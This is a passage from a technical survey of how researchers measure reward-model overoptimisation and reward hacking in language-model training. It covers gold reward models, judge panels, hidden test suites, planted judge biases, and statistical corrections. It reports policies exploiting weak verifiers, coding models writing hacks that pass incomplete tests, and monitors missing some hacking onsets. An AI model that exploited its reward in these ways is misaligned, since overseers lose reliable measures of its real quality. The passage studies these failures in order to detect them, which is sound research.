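The cheap judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong number. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns of the same error in planning, where researchers who count predictions as gold labels will collect too few real ones. Prediction-powered inference does help here, since reaching its half-width of 0.031 with gold labels alone would take about 950 judgments. Rogan–Gladen is hardly better than using the 500 gold labels alone, because it has to estimate both of the judge's error rates from them.

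The formula's advantage is that the calibration set need not be a random sample of the policy's responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore chooses how many good and bad examples to label so that the interval is shorter. If the judge's error rates are the same for every policy, a researcher can also measure them once and reuse them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a language model judged whether pairs of review items were similar, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94 on the calibration set. If that model judged 10 per cent of pairs similar, the formula would correct the share to 8.1 per cent, and it would correct any share below 3.2 per cent to a negative number. The formula also magnifies errors when the judge is weak. If q₀ + q₁ − 1 is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in p becomes an error of ten points in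 θ.

Assuming constant error rates is dangerous when a policy is being optimised. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this assumption judge invariance and allows a calibration set to be reused only if it holds. Suppose the error rates in the example came from the starting policy, and optimisation has since taught the policy to make bad answers look good, so specificity has dropped from 0.71 to 0.40. If the gold judges would now prefer half the responses, the cheap judge prefers 78 per cent. Rogan–Gladen with the old rates adjusts this to 73 per cent, and prediction-powered inference with the old 500 labels gives 69 per cent. Both methods need fresh gold labels from the current policy to recover the gold judges' 50 per cent.

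There is also a limit to how much cheap judgments can reduce the need for gold labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), whom *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) cites, state it in their title, "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data". The limit applies to judges that are no more accurate than the model they evaluate. A small calculation shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose gold judges would accept 90 per cent of a model's answers and the cheap judge's verdicts are also right 90 per cent of the time. At best, the cheap judge catches every bad answer and wrongly rejects an equal number of good ones, so its verdicts have a squared correlation of 0.44 with G. Even with unlimited cheap verdicts and the best λ, each gold label then gives only as much precision as 1/(1 − 0.44) = 1.8 gold labels would alone. As both error rates shrink together, the factor approaches two without reaching it. In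 the earlier example, the saving slightly exceeds a factor of two with the best λ, but the limit does not apply there, because the cheap judge was right 87 per cent of the time and the policy satisfied the gold judges only 62 per cent of the time.

All these methods estimate the average of G, not of U, so they don't reduce the reference error no matter how large the sample is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that human approval is usually the signal for both training and evaluation, so failures in the two will be correlated.

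### How a held-out set wears out

An interval computed from held-out labels is valid for a reward model that the researcher chose without looking at those labels. In practice, a team tries one reward model, looks at the result, changes something and tries again. Each measurement includes some luck, so the version with the best result tends to look better than it is.

Suppose 20 versions have the same true average of r − G, and a team measures each with 500 labels and s = 0.3. The standard error is 0.013. If the sampling errors are independent, the version with the smallest measured gap will look about 0.025 better than it is, or 0.034 better with 100 versions. Measurements on the same responses usually have correlated errors, which reduces the effect. A team that chooses its 20 versions in advance can account for this selection by widening each interval, but it then needs about 2.4 times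 as many labels to get intervals of the original width.

It is harder to allow for a series of changes in which each depends on the last result. An extreme example shows how quickly the error can build up. Suppose 100 "reward models" choose between the responses in 500 labelled pairs by coin toss. If we check each model against the labels, reverse the choices of any that score below 50 per cent, and let all 100 vote, the vote will agree with about 64 per cent of the held-out labels, although it would be right only half the time on new pairs. The models were not trained on the 500 labels in the ordinary sense, but information about the labels leaked into the vote through the 100 accuracy scores.

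The same leak can spoil the corrections. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if the same data are used both to train the predictor and to correct it, the errors look too small and the intervals are too narrow. A team makes much the same mistake if it rewrites its judge model's prompt until the judge agrees with the same 500 gold labels it uses for the correction.

Using one gold set for development and keeping another unused until the final measurement prevents lucky scores on the first set from biasing the result. But a team that picks checkpoints or penalty weights by their gold scores has still made G a second proxy for true human values.

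### Gaikwad's experiment

The slopes in the first version of Gaikwad's paper range from 0.03 to 0.09 per unit of pressure. They come from 75 training runs, with three random seeds for each combination of method and pressure, and the runs cost less than $250 in total. The main text does not say who made the gold labels or how many there were, so a reader can't tell how precise the measurements were or what they measured.

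A half-width of 0.01 for each of the 25 combinations of method and pressure would take about 86,000 labels at s = 0.3. Even if the whole $250 budget went to labels, leaving nothing for computing, each would have cost less than a third of a cent. This suggests that Gaikwad either used far fewer labels or had a machine produce them. Gaikwad reports in an appendix that combining five raters on safety questions halved the variance of the gap, but doesn't identify the raters or say how many answers they judged. If the raters' errors were independent, disagreement between raters accounted for about five-eighths of the original variance.

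Training with three seeds shows how much the result varies between runs, but a 95% interval based on three runs has to use a multiplier of 4.3 instead of 1.96. Repeating the training also does not correct errors in the labels.

The ranking of the methods means little because they had different units of pressure and different proxies, whose scores may not share a scale. For RLHF, even the direction of pressure is unclear. Gaikwad describes the pressure as the KL coefficient, but a higher KL coefficient usually means a heavier penalty and therefore less pressure.

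Comparisons within one method avoid most of these problems. According to the appendix, a tighter KL penalty cut the RLHF slope by 18 per cent and the proxy score by 10 per cent. Both changes are in the expected direction, but 18 per cent of the 0.09 slope is only 0.016 per unit of pressure, and Gaikwad gives no interval for that reduction.

In the revised paper, Gaikwad replaces these results with protocols for future experiments, with placeholder figures. The protocols call for estimating the bias in ordinary preference labels from "held out adjudicated comparisons", another term for gold labels.

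## Reward models in the role of the human

To find the point where optimisation starts to do harm, researchers must take measurements at many levels of optimisation pressure, and each measurement may need thousands of new gold labels. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these labels from people by replacing the human judge with a second, larger reward model. This gold reward model labels the training data and scores the final responses. Within the experiment, its score is defined as the true utility, so the reference error is zero and the measured gap equals the true gap.

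Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early work on instruction-following models, as their gold model. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, with no random error. They held out 10 per cent of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to compute validation loss and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence.

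A gold model also makes it easier to put reward models' scores on a common scale. Gao and colleagues recentred every model on the starting policy and gave the gold scores a variance of 1. Training on labels that marked every preference as certain had made the proxies overconfident, so the researchers rescaled each proxy to fit the probabilities implied by the gold scores.

### The two curves

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

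best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are fitted separately for each method. In both formulas, a governs the early gains and b the losses that later overtake them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, at a height of a²/4b. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gold score would peak one point above its starting value at 4 nats, which is about best-of-147, and would be back where it started at 16 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near the start.

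The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This was a more demanding test than the one for the reinforcement learning formula, where they fitted a and b to the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest.

They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rose faster at high KL divergence than their fits predicted. The curves therefore predict the responses' gold scores but not the measured gap, which also depends on r.

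Larger proxy reward models led to higher peak gold scores. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Comparing methods is harder because PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

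The KL penalty is the usual safeguard against overoptimisation. In these experiments, it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably raising the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

### Why the gold score falls

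The simplest explanation for a gap is noise. Suppose that r = G + Z, where Z is an error independent of G and both are normally distributed. The covariance between G and r is then Var(G), and the variance of r is Var(G) + Var(Z). Regressing G on r gives the average gold score of responses with a proxy score of c:

E[G | r = c] = E[G] + (c − E[G] − E[Z]) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z)).

If both averages are zero and both variances are 1, responses with a proxy score of 4 have an average gold score of 2. As in the earlier example of independent noise, the gap between the two scores grows while the gold score keeps rising. Here, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score.

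The gold scores in the experiments rose and then fell, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation. One possible explanation is that Z is sometimes enormous, so an extremely high proxy score is more likely to come from a rare large error than from an excellent response. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. They attribute most of b to such failures and think the independent noise contributes to lowering a.

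### How much a proxy can learn from more comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the average validation loss was 0.686, and four passes lowered it only to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised the gold scores, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect.

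Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The argument treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of gold rewards with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of a starting policy that has no information about the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). The amount of data also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give the policy no basis for favouring any others. If a share p of all responses suits a given prompt, the policy is in effect choosing the best of about 2pM draws, so it gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With p = 1, a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises this limit by 37 per cent, from 3.8σ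 to 5.2σ.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they took its highest average gold score across all values of n, then fitted a straight line to these peaks as a function of √log M. The line explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with error-free labels. It explained 95 to 96 per cent when they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of them.

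These fits are better evidence that growth with M is slow than that it follows √log M. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well as √log M with error-free labels (99.0 per cent against 99.2) and slightly better with noisy ones. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because √log M only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range. For the larger proxies with error-free labels, √log M did fit significantly better. Aouad and colleagues also kept 300 comparisons per prompt throughout, so the number of prompts rose with the number of comparisons, from two in the smallest dataset to a thousand in the largest. The improvement may be due as much to the variety of prompts as to the number of comparisons.

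The fits do not test the K part of the formula, since the researchers used gold scores to choose the best n for each proxy. They advise setting K near log(pM), arguing that a larger K risks overoptimisation. But a developer doesn't know p, and the theorem does not predict any fall in gold reward. Its proof uses a proxy that scores each response by the average gold reward the comparisons imply, and optimising that proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The theory therefore describes the most that M comparisons can achieve, while the fall occurs because actual reward models score unfamiliar responses inaccurately.

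In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) looked for the best stopping point instead. Their gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences for the AlpacaFarm simulator. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, either error-free or with 25 per cent label noise. They then used each proxy to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell as n increased.

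The HedgeTune method estimates the n at which the true reward stops rising. It relies on a theorem that the average true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point. The theorem is stated for any true reward, which is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1 per cent, and 0 for the rest. The average then rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and then climbs towards 1. The theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

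HedgeTune also needs true-reward scores for a sample of responses. In a simulation, the gold model supplies them easily, but a developer who wants to use the method for human preferences has to collect gold labels first. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these labels from a language-model judge or a more powerful reward model, which puts another model in the role of the human.

### Asking people about the optimised responses

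In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, published two years before Gao's simulation, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people judge the results of overoptimisation directly. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then optimised several policies against an early version of it, using KL penalties of different strengths. Paid labellers compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the labellers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, by a growing margin, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

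This experiment shows that a rise and fall also occurs with human judges. It has far fewer measurements than the simulations, and human labels are less reliable than a gold model's. Two labellers agreed on 71 per cent of pairs of summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter policy before reinforcement learning, and on 60 per cent of pairs from the optimised policy. The difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, but if it is real, gold labels become noisier as optimisation proceeds, so a researcher needs more of them.

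The labellers' judgments could also reveal errors that the reward model had not learned from people. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then had other labellers and the reward model choose between the versions. When the edit made the summary longer, both chose the improved version 89 per cent of the time. When it made the summary shorter, the labellers chose it 76 per cent of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model 66 per cent, according to the paper's appendix. Relative to the labellers, the reward model had a ten-point bias against short summaries. The labellers' own drop from 89 to 76 per cent may mean that the shortening edits were smaller improvements or that people also favour length, but their choices alone can't show which.

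### Splitting the preference data in half

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) considered human comparisons of policies at different stages of training the rigorous test, but slow and expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they used the half-split that Lambert recounts, with one reward model for training and another for checking. They ran it with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and checked each with test models of the same seven sizes. The scores from the training and test reward models diverged in every case, and larger reward models were harder to exploit.

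The regression formula shows what such a split can detect. Let the two reward models give scores of

r₁ = U + S + e₁ and r₂ = U + S + e₂,

where S is an error that runs through the whole dataset, and e₁ and e₂ are errors peculiar to each half. Suppose all four quantities are independent and normal, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Responses that score 6 on the first model then score 4 on the second, on average, but their true utility averages only 2. The split gives a gap of 2, which is the overfitting to one half of the data. The true gap is 4, and the missing 2 points come from S.

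Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive because the two models may fail in correlated ways, and their paper contains a likely example of S. In an early version of the assistant, many policies answered any mildly sensitive message by recommending therapy or professional help. The researchers traced this to their harmlessness data, in which crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two responses. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request looks like. A random split puts this flaw into both halves of the data, so the test model would presumably have scored the therapy answers highly too. The experiment was also poorly suited to finding a bias towards long answers, because Bai and colleagues limited responses to 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words.

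When crowdworkers compared policies from different stages of training, the reward model's predictions turned out to be much too optimistic. Part of the discrepancy came from a difference in the conversations, not from optimisation. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies they were comparing. Rescoring these live conversations with the reward model removed a significant part of the discrepancy. A half-split that scores only the training-style replies cannot detect this problem either, because both reward models score the same unrealistic conversations.

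### From the gold model to human values

A gold reward model removes many of these complications by fixing the target. Researchers can then record exactly how a learner with limited data and capacity departs from that target under optimisation, which no experiment with human judges has matched. The experiment does not measure how far the target is from human values. If the gold model's score is U + S and the proxy adds its own error e, the numbers are the same as in the half-split. At a proxy score of 6, the experiment finds a gap of 2 when the true gap is 4.

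Gao and colleagues call this mismatch between the labels and what people actually want the main limitation of their work. They also warn that their results may not carry over to people because reward models may be too similar to one another. Their proxies and gold model all used the GPT-3 architecture, and it may be easier to train a proxy to match a similar model than to match a human judge. The simulation would then understate even the gap between a reward model and its human labellers. Aouad and colleagues used different model families for the gold model and the proxies, which reduces this concern, but they leave tests with human preferences to future work. Other researchers use panels of judges as the reference instead, but this doesn't show how close the new reference is to human values.

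One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows that a gold model can be obviously wrong. They asked the policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, best-of-n chose the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000 draws, it chose an answer describing a pothole as "a structural vulnerability". The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, so the experiment, which defines quality by gold score, counted it as better than the correct one.

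## Judge panels, hidden tests and planted biases as the reference

A gold reward model is a single model and may share weaknesses with the proxies trained on its labels. A panel of strong language models from different developers should share fewer weaknesses with the reward it checks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such a panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to check policies they had trained on rubrics.

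A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for responses to one prompt. For example, a criterion might require a response to name at least three symptoms of a disease. A language model called the verifier classifies each criterion as met or unmet. The reward is the combined weight of the criteria classified as met, divided by the total weight. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and the verifier credits the first and last criteria, the reward is 0.7.

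Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they trained once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded responses only for evaluation. The training verifier's score is the proxy reward r, and the panel's score is G. Both scores use the same rubrics, weights and grading instructions, so they share a scale and differ only where the graders disagree.

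### The exploitation rate

The researchers graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts per domain at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They call a criterion newly credited if the training verifier marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the checkpoint before. Then

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

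| Domain | Training verifier | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 83% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 76% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92% | Stays at 15–21% |
| Science | Strong | 92% | Stays at 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, r kept rising while G levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points. With the strong verifier, r and G stayed close together.

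Part of the exploitation rate is ordinary grading error that the policy did not cause. The panel judged that the untrained policy met only about a quarter of the medical criteria. The weak verifier wrongly credited 10 per cent of all criteria, so it was already wrong about roughly a third of those it credited. The rise in the exploitation rate from 39 to 65 per cent is therefore better evidence of exploitation than either figure alone. The later figure is also hard to interpret, because a criterion that the policy loses at one checkpoint and regains at the next counts as newly credited again.

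Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because a credit counts as incorrect only if every judge rejects it. This holds if the panel never unanimously rejects a criterion that the response meets. Without that assumption, the rates can be too high or too low.

They also sorted all 53,447 incorrect credits by cause, using language models to write and classify the explanations. In 36 per cent of cases, the verifier credited a criterion with several parts when the response covered only some of them. In 35 per cent, it credited something the response left unsaid or unsupported, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the required one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in almost the same proportions. If two verifiers of such different quality fail in the same ways, the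 panel's models may too, and the count leaves out any error that even one panel judge shares.

### How good the panel is

The researchers checked the panel against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each domain as met or not met. They report macro-F1, the average of a grader's F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for each class combines the share of the grader's verdicts for that class that are right with the share of criteria in that class that the grader correctly identifies. A perfect score is 100.

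By the experts' standard, the weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and their unanimous rejections scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. The strong training verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1, about as well as the panel. These figures therefore give little reason to assume that the panel is right when it rejects 15 to 28 per cent of the strong verifier's new credits.

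Panel members also agree with each other much more than with the experts. On the untrained policy's responses, each member matched the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria. If two judges each erred independently on a fifth of the criteria, they would agree on only 68 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the expert labels cover different prompts and responses, and some of the mismatch must come from the experts' own inconsistency. Mahmoud and colleagues note that on similar benchmarks, human graders agree with one another about as well as the panel agrees with the experts. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 models, so the check doesn't directly measure the panel's accuracy on heavily optimised responses.

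HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provides a more independent check. GPT-4.1 graded the two medical policies on 1,000 of its conversations. The policy trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The other policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. The paper says the weak run lost 25 per cent of its earlier gain, but the loss calculated from the scores is 19 per cent. The decline supports the panel's finding that the weak run stopped improving, although a language model again did the grading and each run used only one random seed.

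The paper also proposes a diagnostic that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The same policy then computes how probable each response is with and without the rubric:

self-internalization gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to respond without the rubric as it would if it could see it. Its size estimates the KL divergence between responding with and without the rubric, in nats per token. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the training verifier's score peaked at or near the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. In the weak-verifier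 medical runs, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 per cent of the best panel score, and stopping at the training reward's peak lost 0.45 to 1.81 per cent, so the benefit was small.

### Taking away the rubric

The panel's grades and the self-internalization gap both use the rubrics that the policy trained on. To see what effect the rubrics themselves had, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models choose between responses from the final policy of the strong medical run and the untrained policy on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it.

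On 432 prompts, a majority of the panel reached a decision both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained policy on 373 of these (86 per cent) with the rubric, and the untrained policy on 355 (82 per cent) without it. (The paper's text gives 85.8 and 78.4 per cent, which do not match its counts.) On 304 prompts, the same three models chose the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained one without it.

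The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 28 to 43 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 52 to 50 per cent. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. On a seven-point scale, the rubric-free judges' ratings rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

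A panel that uses the training rubric cannot detect this kind of failure. Suppose a rubric lists ten facts with equal weights, and the policy learns to include four more of them along with three false claims that no criterion covers. The verifier and the panel both correctly credit the four facts, so r and G each rise by 0.4 and the measured gap stays at zero. Using the same rubric for both scores lets researchers attribute any difference between r and G to the verifier, but it also hides the rubric's faults, which affect both scores equally.

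A more accurate verifier helps but does not remove those faults. Replacing the weak verifier with the strong one reduced the fall in the overall rubric-free rating from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The self-internalization gap did not reveal the remaining decline, since it kept moving towards zero until the end of training in the strong-verifier runs.

The rubric-free judges do not measure true utility either. They are the same three models, and their instructions contain their own scoring scheme. An answer with five or more false claims gets the lowest mark for factual correctness, however long it is, and a long list with several errors should score below a shorter answer with none. An answer three times as long therefore loses marks even if the same proportion of its claims is false.

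This matters because the false claims seem to have come mainly from the extra length. For a given prompt, responses that met more of the presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of their claims that were false was no higher (−0.01). So the judges' verdict depends partly on how the researchers chose to weigh completeness against brevity. On HealthBench, where the trained policy's answers were only about two-thirds longer than the untrained policy's, the judges preferred the untrained policy on 57 per cent of the decided prompts. The two sets of verdicts can't both be right about the 304 reversals, but finding out which is wrong would take other evidence, such as the judgements of doctors who read both answers.

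### Hidden tests

Researchers can avoid this dispute by choosing tasks in which they define the true objective themselves, as Pan and colleagues did with their simulated environments. For language models, the closest equivalent is programming, where an incomplete set of tests serves as the proxy and a fuller set as the reference.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports training a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete test suite. The pass rate on that suite rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, leaving a gap of 0.74 between the two rates. By the end, nearly 65 per cent of solutions were hacks, meaning that they passed at least 80 per cent of the training tests but less than 10 per cent of the complete suite. For a period before hacks became the majority, many solutions passed the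 training suite but only part of the complete one.

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) compare a proxy reward with a true reward, which serves as the reference. Each of their programming problems has ten tests. The true reward is 1 if a program passes all ten, while the proxy is 1 only if it passes at least one and fails at least one. They count a program as a hack when the proxy exceeds the true reward. Across three models, 59 to 67 per cent of programs were hacks after training on the proxy, compared with 11 to 15 per cent after training on the true reward.

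The proxy gives no reward to a program that passes every test, so it is wrong by design, not just incomplete. The hack rates therefore don't measure how often an ordinary gap in a test suite leads a model to hack. The definition of a hack also includes programs with accidental bugs if they pass some of the tests, which may explain much of the hack rate in the models trained on the true reward.

As Yan and Hewitt acknowledge, passing ten tests doesn't guarantee that a program is correct. A faulty test can also cause the opposite error. If one of the ten tests expects the wrong output, a correct program passes the other nine and fails that one, so it earns the proxy reward, misses the true reward and counts as a hack.

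In another of their tasks, the prompt sets a word limit and the proxy rewards the model for exceeding it. Counting words leaves almost no room for error, and the hack rate was 100 per cent after training on the proxy and zero otherwise. But the reference measures only length, so a one-word reply to any request would earn the full true reward.

### Planted biases

For open-ended answers there is no complete test suite, but researchers can add a known error to a judge and watch the policy find it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for this purpose. One language-model judge grades each response against a rubric, and its score is the clean reward. A second judge looks for a chosen feature. The proxy is

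r = clean reward + α · b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The gap between proxy and clean reward is therefore exactly half the share of responses that contain the feature. A gap of 0.10 means that 20 per cent of them do.

The four planted biases favoured certain words, a fixed format, warm closing phrases and self-praise. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. They defined the start of hacking as the step at which both the gap and the feature's frequency among top-scoring responses passed set thresholds. To limit the effect of any one choice, they tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

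Six of the eight runs led to hacking. The table's last column gives IFBench scores, which measure instruction following, for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench scores for the medical runs.

| Training data | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None, before training | – | 31.7 |
| VerInstruct | None, after training | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
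| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None, before training | – | 42.8 |
| HealthBench | None, after training | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Warm closings | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

All six planted biases reduced performance compared with training on the clean reward. Self-praise took the longest to appear and lowered performance the most on both benchmarks. On HealthBench, the policies that exploited certain words or warm closings still scored slightly better than the untrained policy, so a growing gap did not mean that training had made them worse overall.

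The researchers suggest that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the feature already tends to appear in good answers. They measured this association over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Its rank correlation with the onset of hacking is −0.83, in the direction they expected, but with only six runs it falls just short of statistical significance.

CHERRL's clean reward is itself a score from a 27-billion-parameter language model, so it is correct by construction only about the planted bonus. Two of the paper's authors graded responses from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the model's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about as large as the gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 used to date the onset. The clean judge's errors don't affect the onset dates, because they enter both scores and cancel. For the same reason, the gap can't reveal a policy that exploits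 those errors, just as a panel using the training rubric can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

Other judges may also reward the behavior that a planted bias rewards. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that a language model grades, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. The researchers suspect that some of the hacks match that judge's preferences.

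Because the onsets are known, researchers can use them to test methods for detecting hacking from training logs. The best detector in the paper, an agent that compares responses from different stages of training, estimated the six onsets with a total error of 120 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each sampled step separately did not detect three of the six cases.

These results do not estimate how often a detector would find a bias that nobody knows about. The researchers picked features that are easy to describe and recognise in the text, planted them one at a time, and chose how much each was worth. Raising the bonus size α from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for certain words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70, so the timing depends on that choice. A real judge might have a small preference for plausible false claims, which no search for repeated phrases would find. The two runs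 without hacking also show that a policy can leave a bias unexploited for a whole training run, so finding no hacking in a log is not evidence that the judge is unbiased.

### A small human check

People can object to faults that no one thought to plant or write into a rubric. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, used human judges in this way for image generation. They trained an image model to render legible text and measured success with character-recognition software, which scores only the words in the picture. One existing method, FlowDPO, raised the text score from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered the prompt-matching score from 0.63 to 0.46 and a predicted human preference score from 8.68 to 6.83.

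Automatic scores can't settle whether images are better, so Han and colleagues also ran a human comparison on 30 prompts. They report that their method was competitive on text accuracy and generally preferred on visual quality. Such a small comparison can confirm only large differences. If there are no ties, one method must win on at least 21 of the 30 prompts for the result to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A method that people prefer 60 per cent of the time would reach that number in fewer than one in five such comparisons. Mahmoud's panel graded thousands of criteria at every checkpoint, which made its estimates more precise, but only for what the rubrics covered.

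## When gold labels share the errors of the training labels

In Mahmoud's medical experiment, the same rubrics shaped the training reward and the panel's grades, so their faults cancelled when the researchers compared the two scores. Any error that the training labels and the gold labels have in common cancels in the same way. To see what this does to the measurement, write the two scores as

r = U + s + t

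G = U + s + e,

where s is the shared error, t is error that only the proxy reward makes, and e is error that only the gold judges make. (From here on, s no longer stands for a standard deviation.) The true gap is the average of s + t, but

r − G = t − e,

so the shared error disappears from the measured gap, however large it is. If the gold judges' own errors average zero, the measured gap is just the average of t.

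The split between shared and separate error is partly a convention. Suppose the reward model overrates polite answers by 0.3 and the gold judges overrate them by 0.1. The natural split is s = 0.1 and t = 0.2, but s = 0.3 and e = −0.2 would give the same scores. Either way, the true gap exceeds the measured gap by the average of s + e, which is the reference error, G − U.

As the example of the polished answers showed, the reference error distorts the trend only if it changes with optimisation. By the covariance identity, the measured gap changes with β at the rate

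Cov(r − G, r) = Cov(r − U, r) − Cov(G − U, r).

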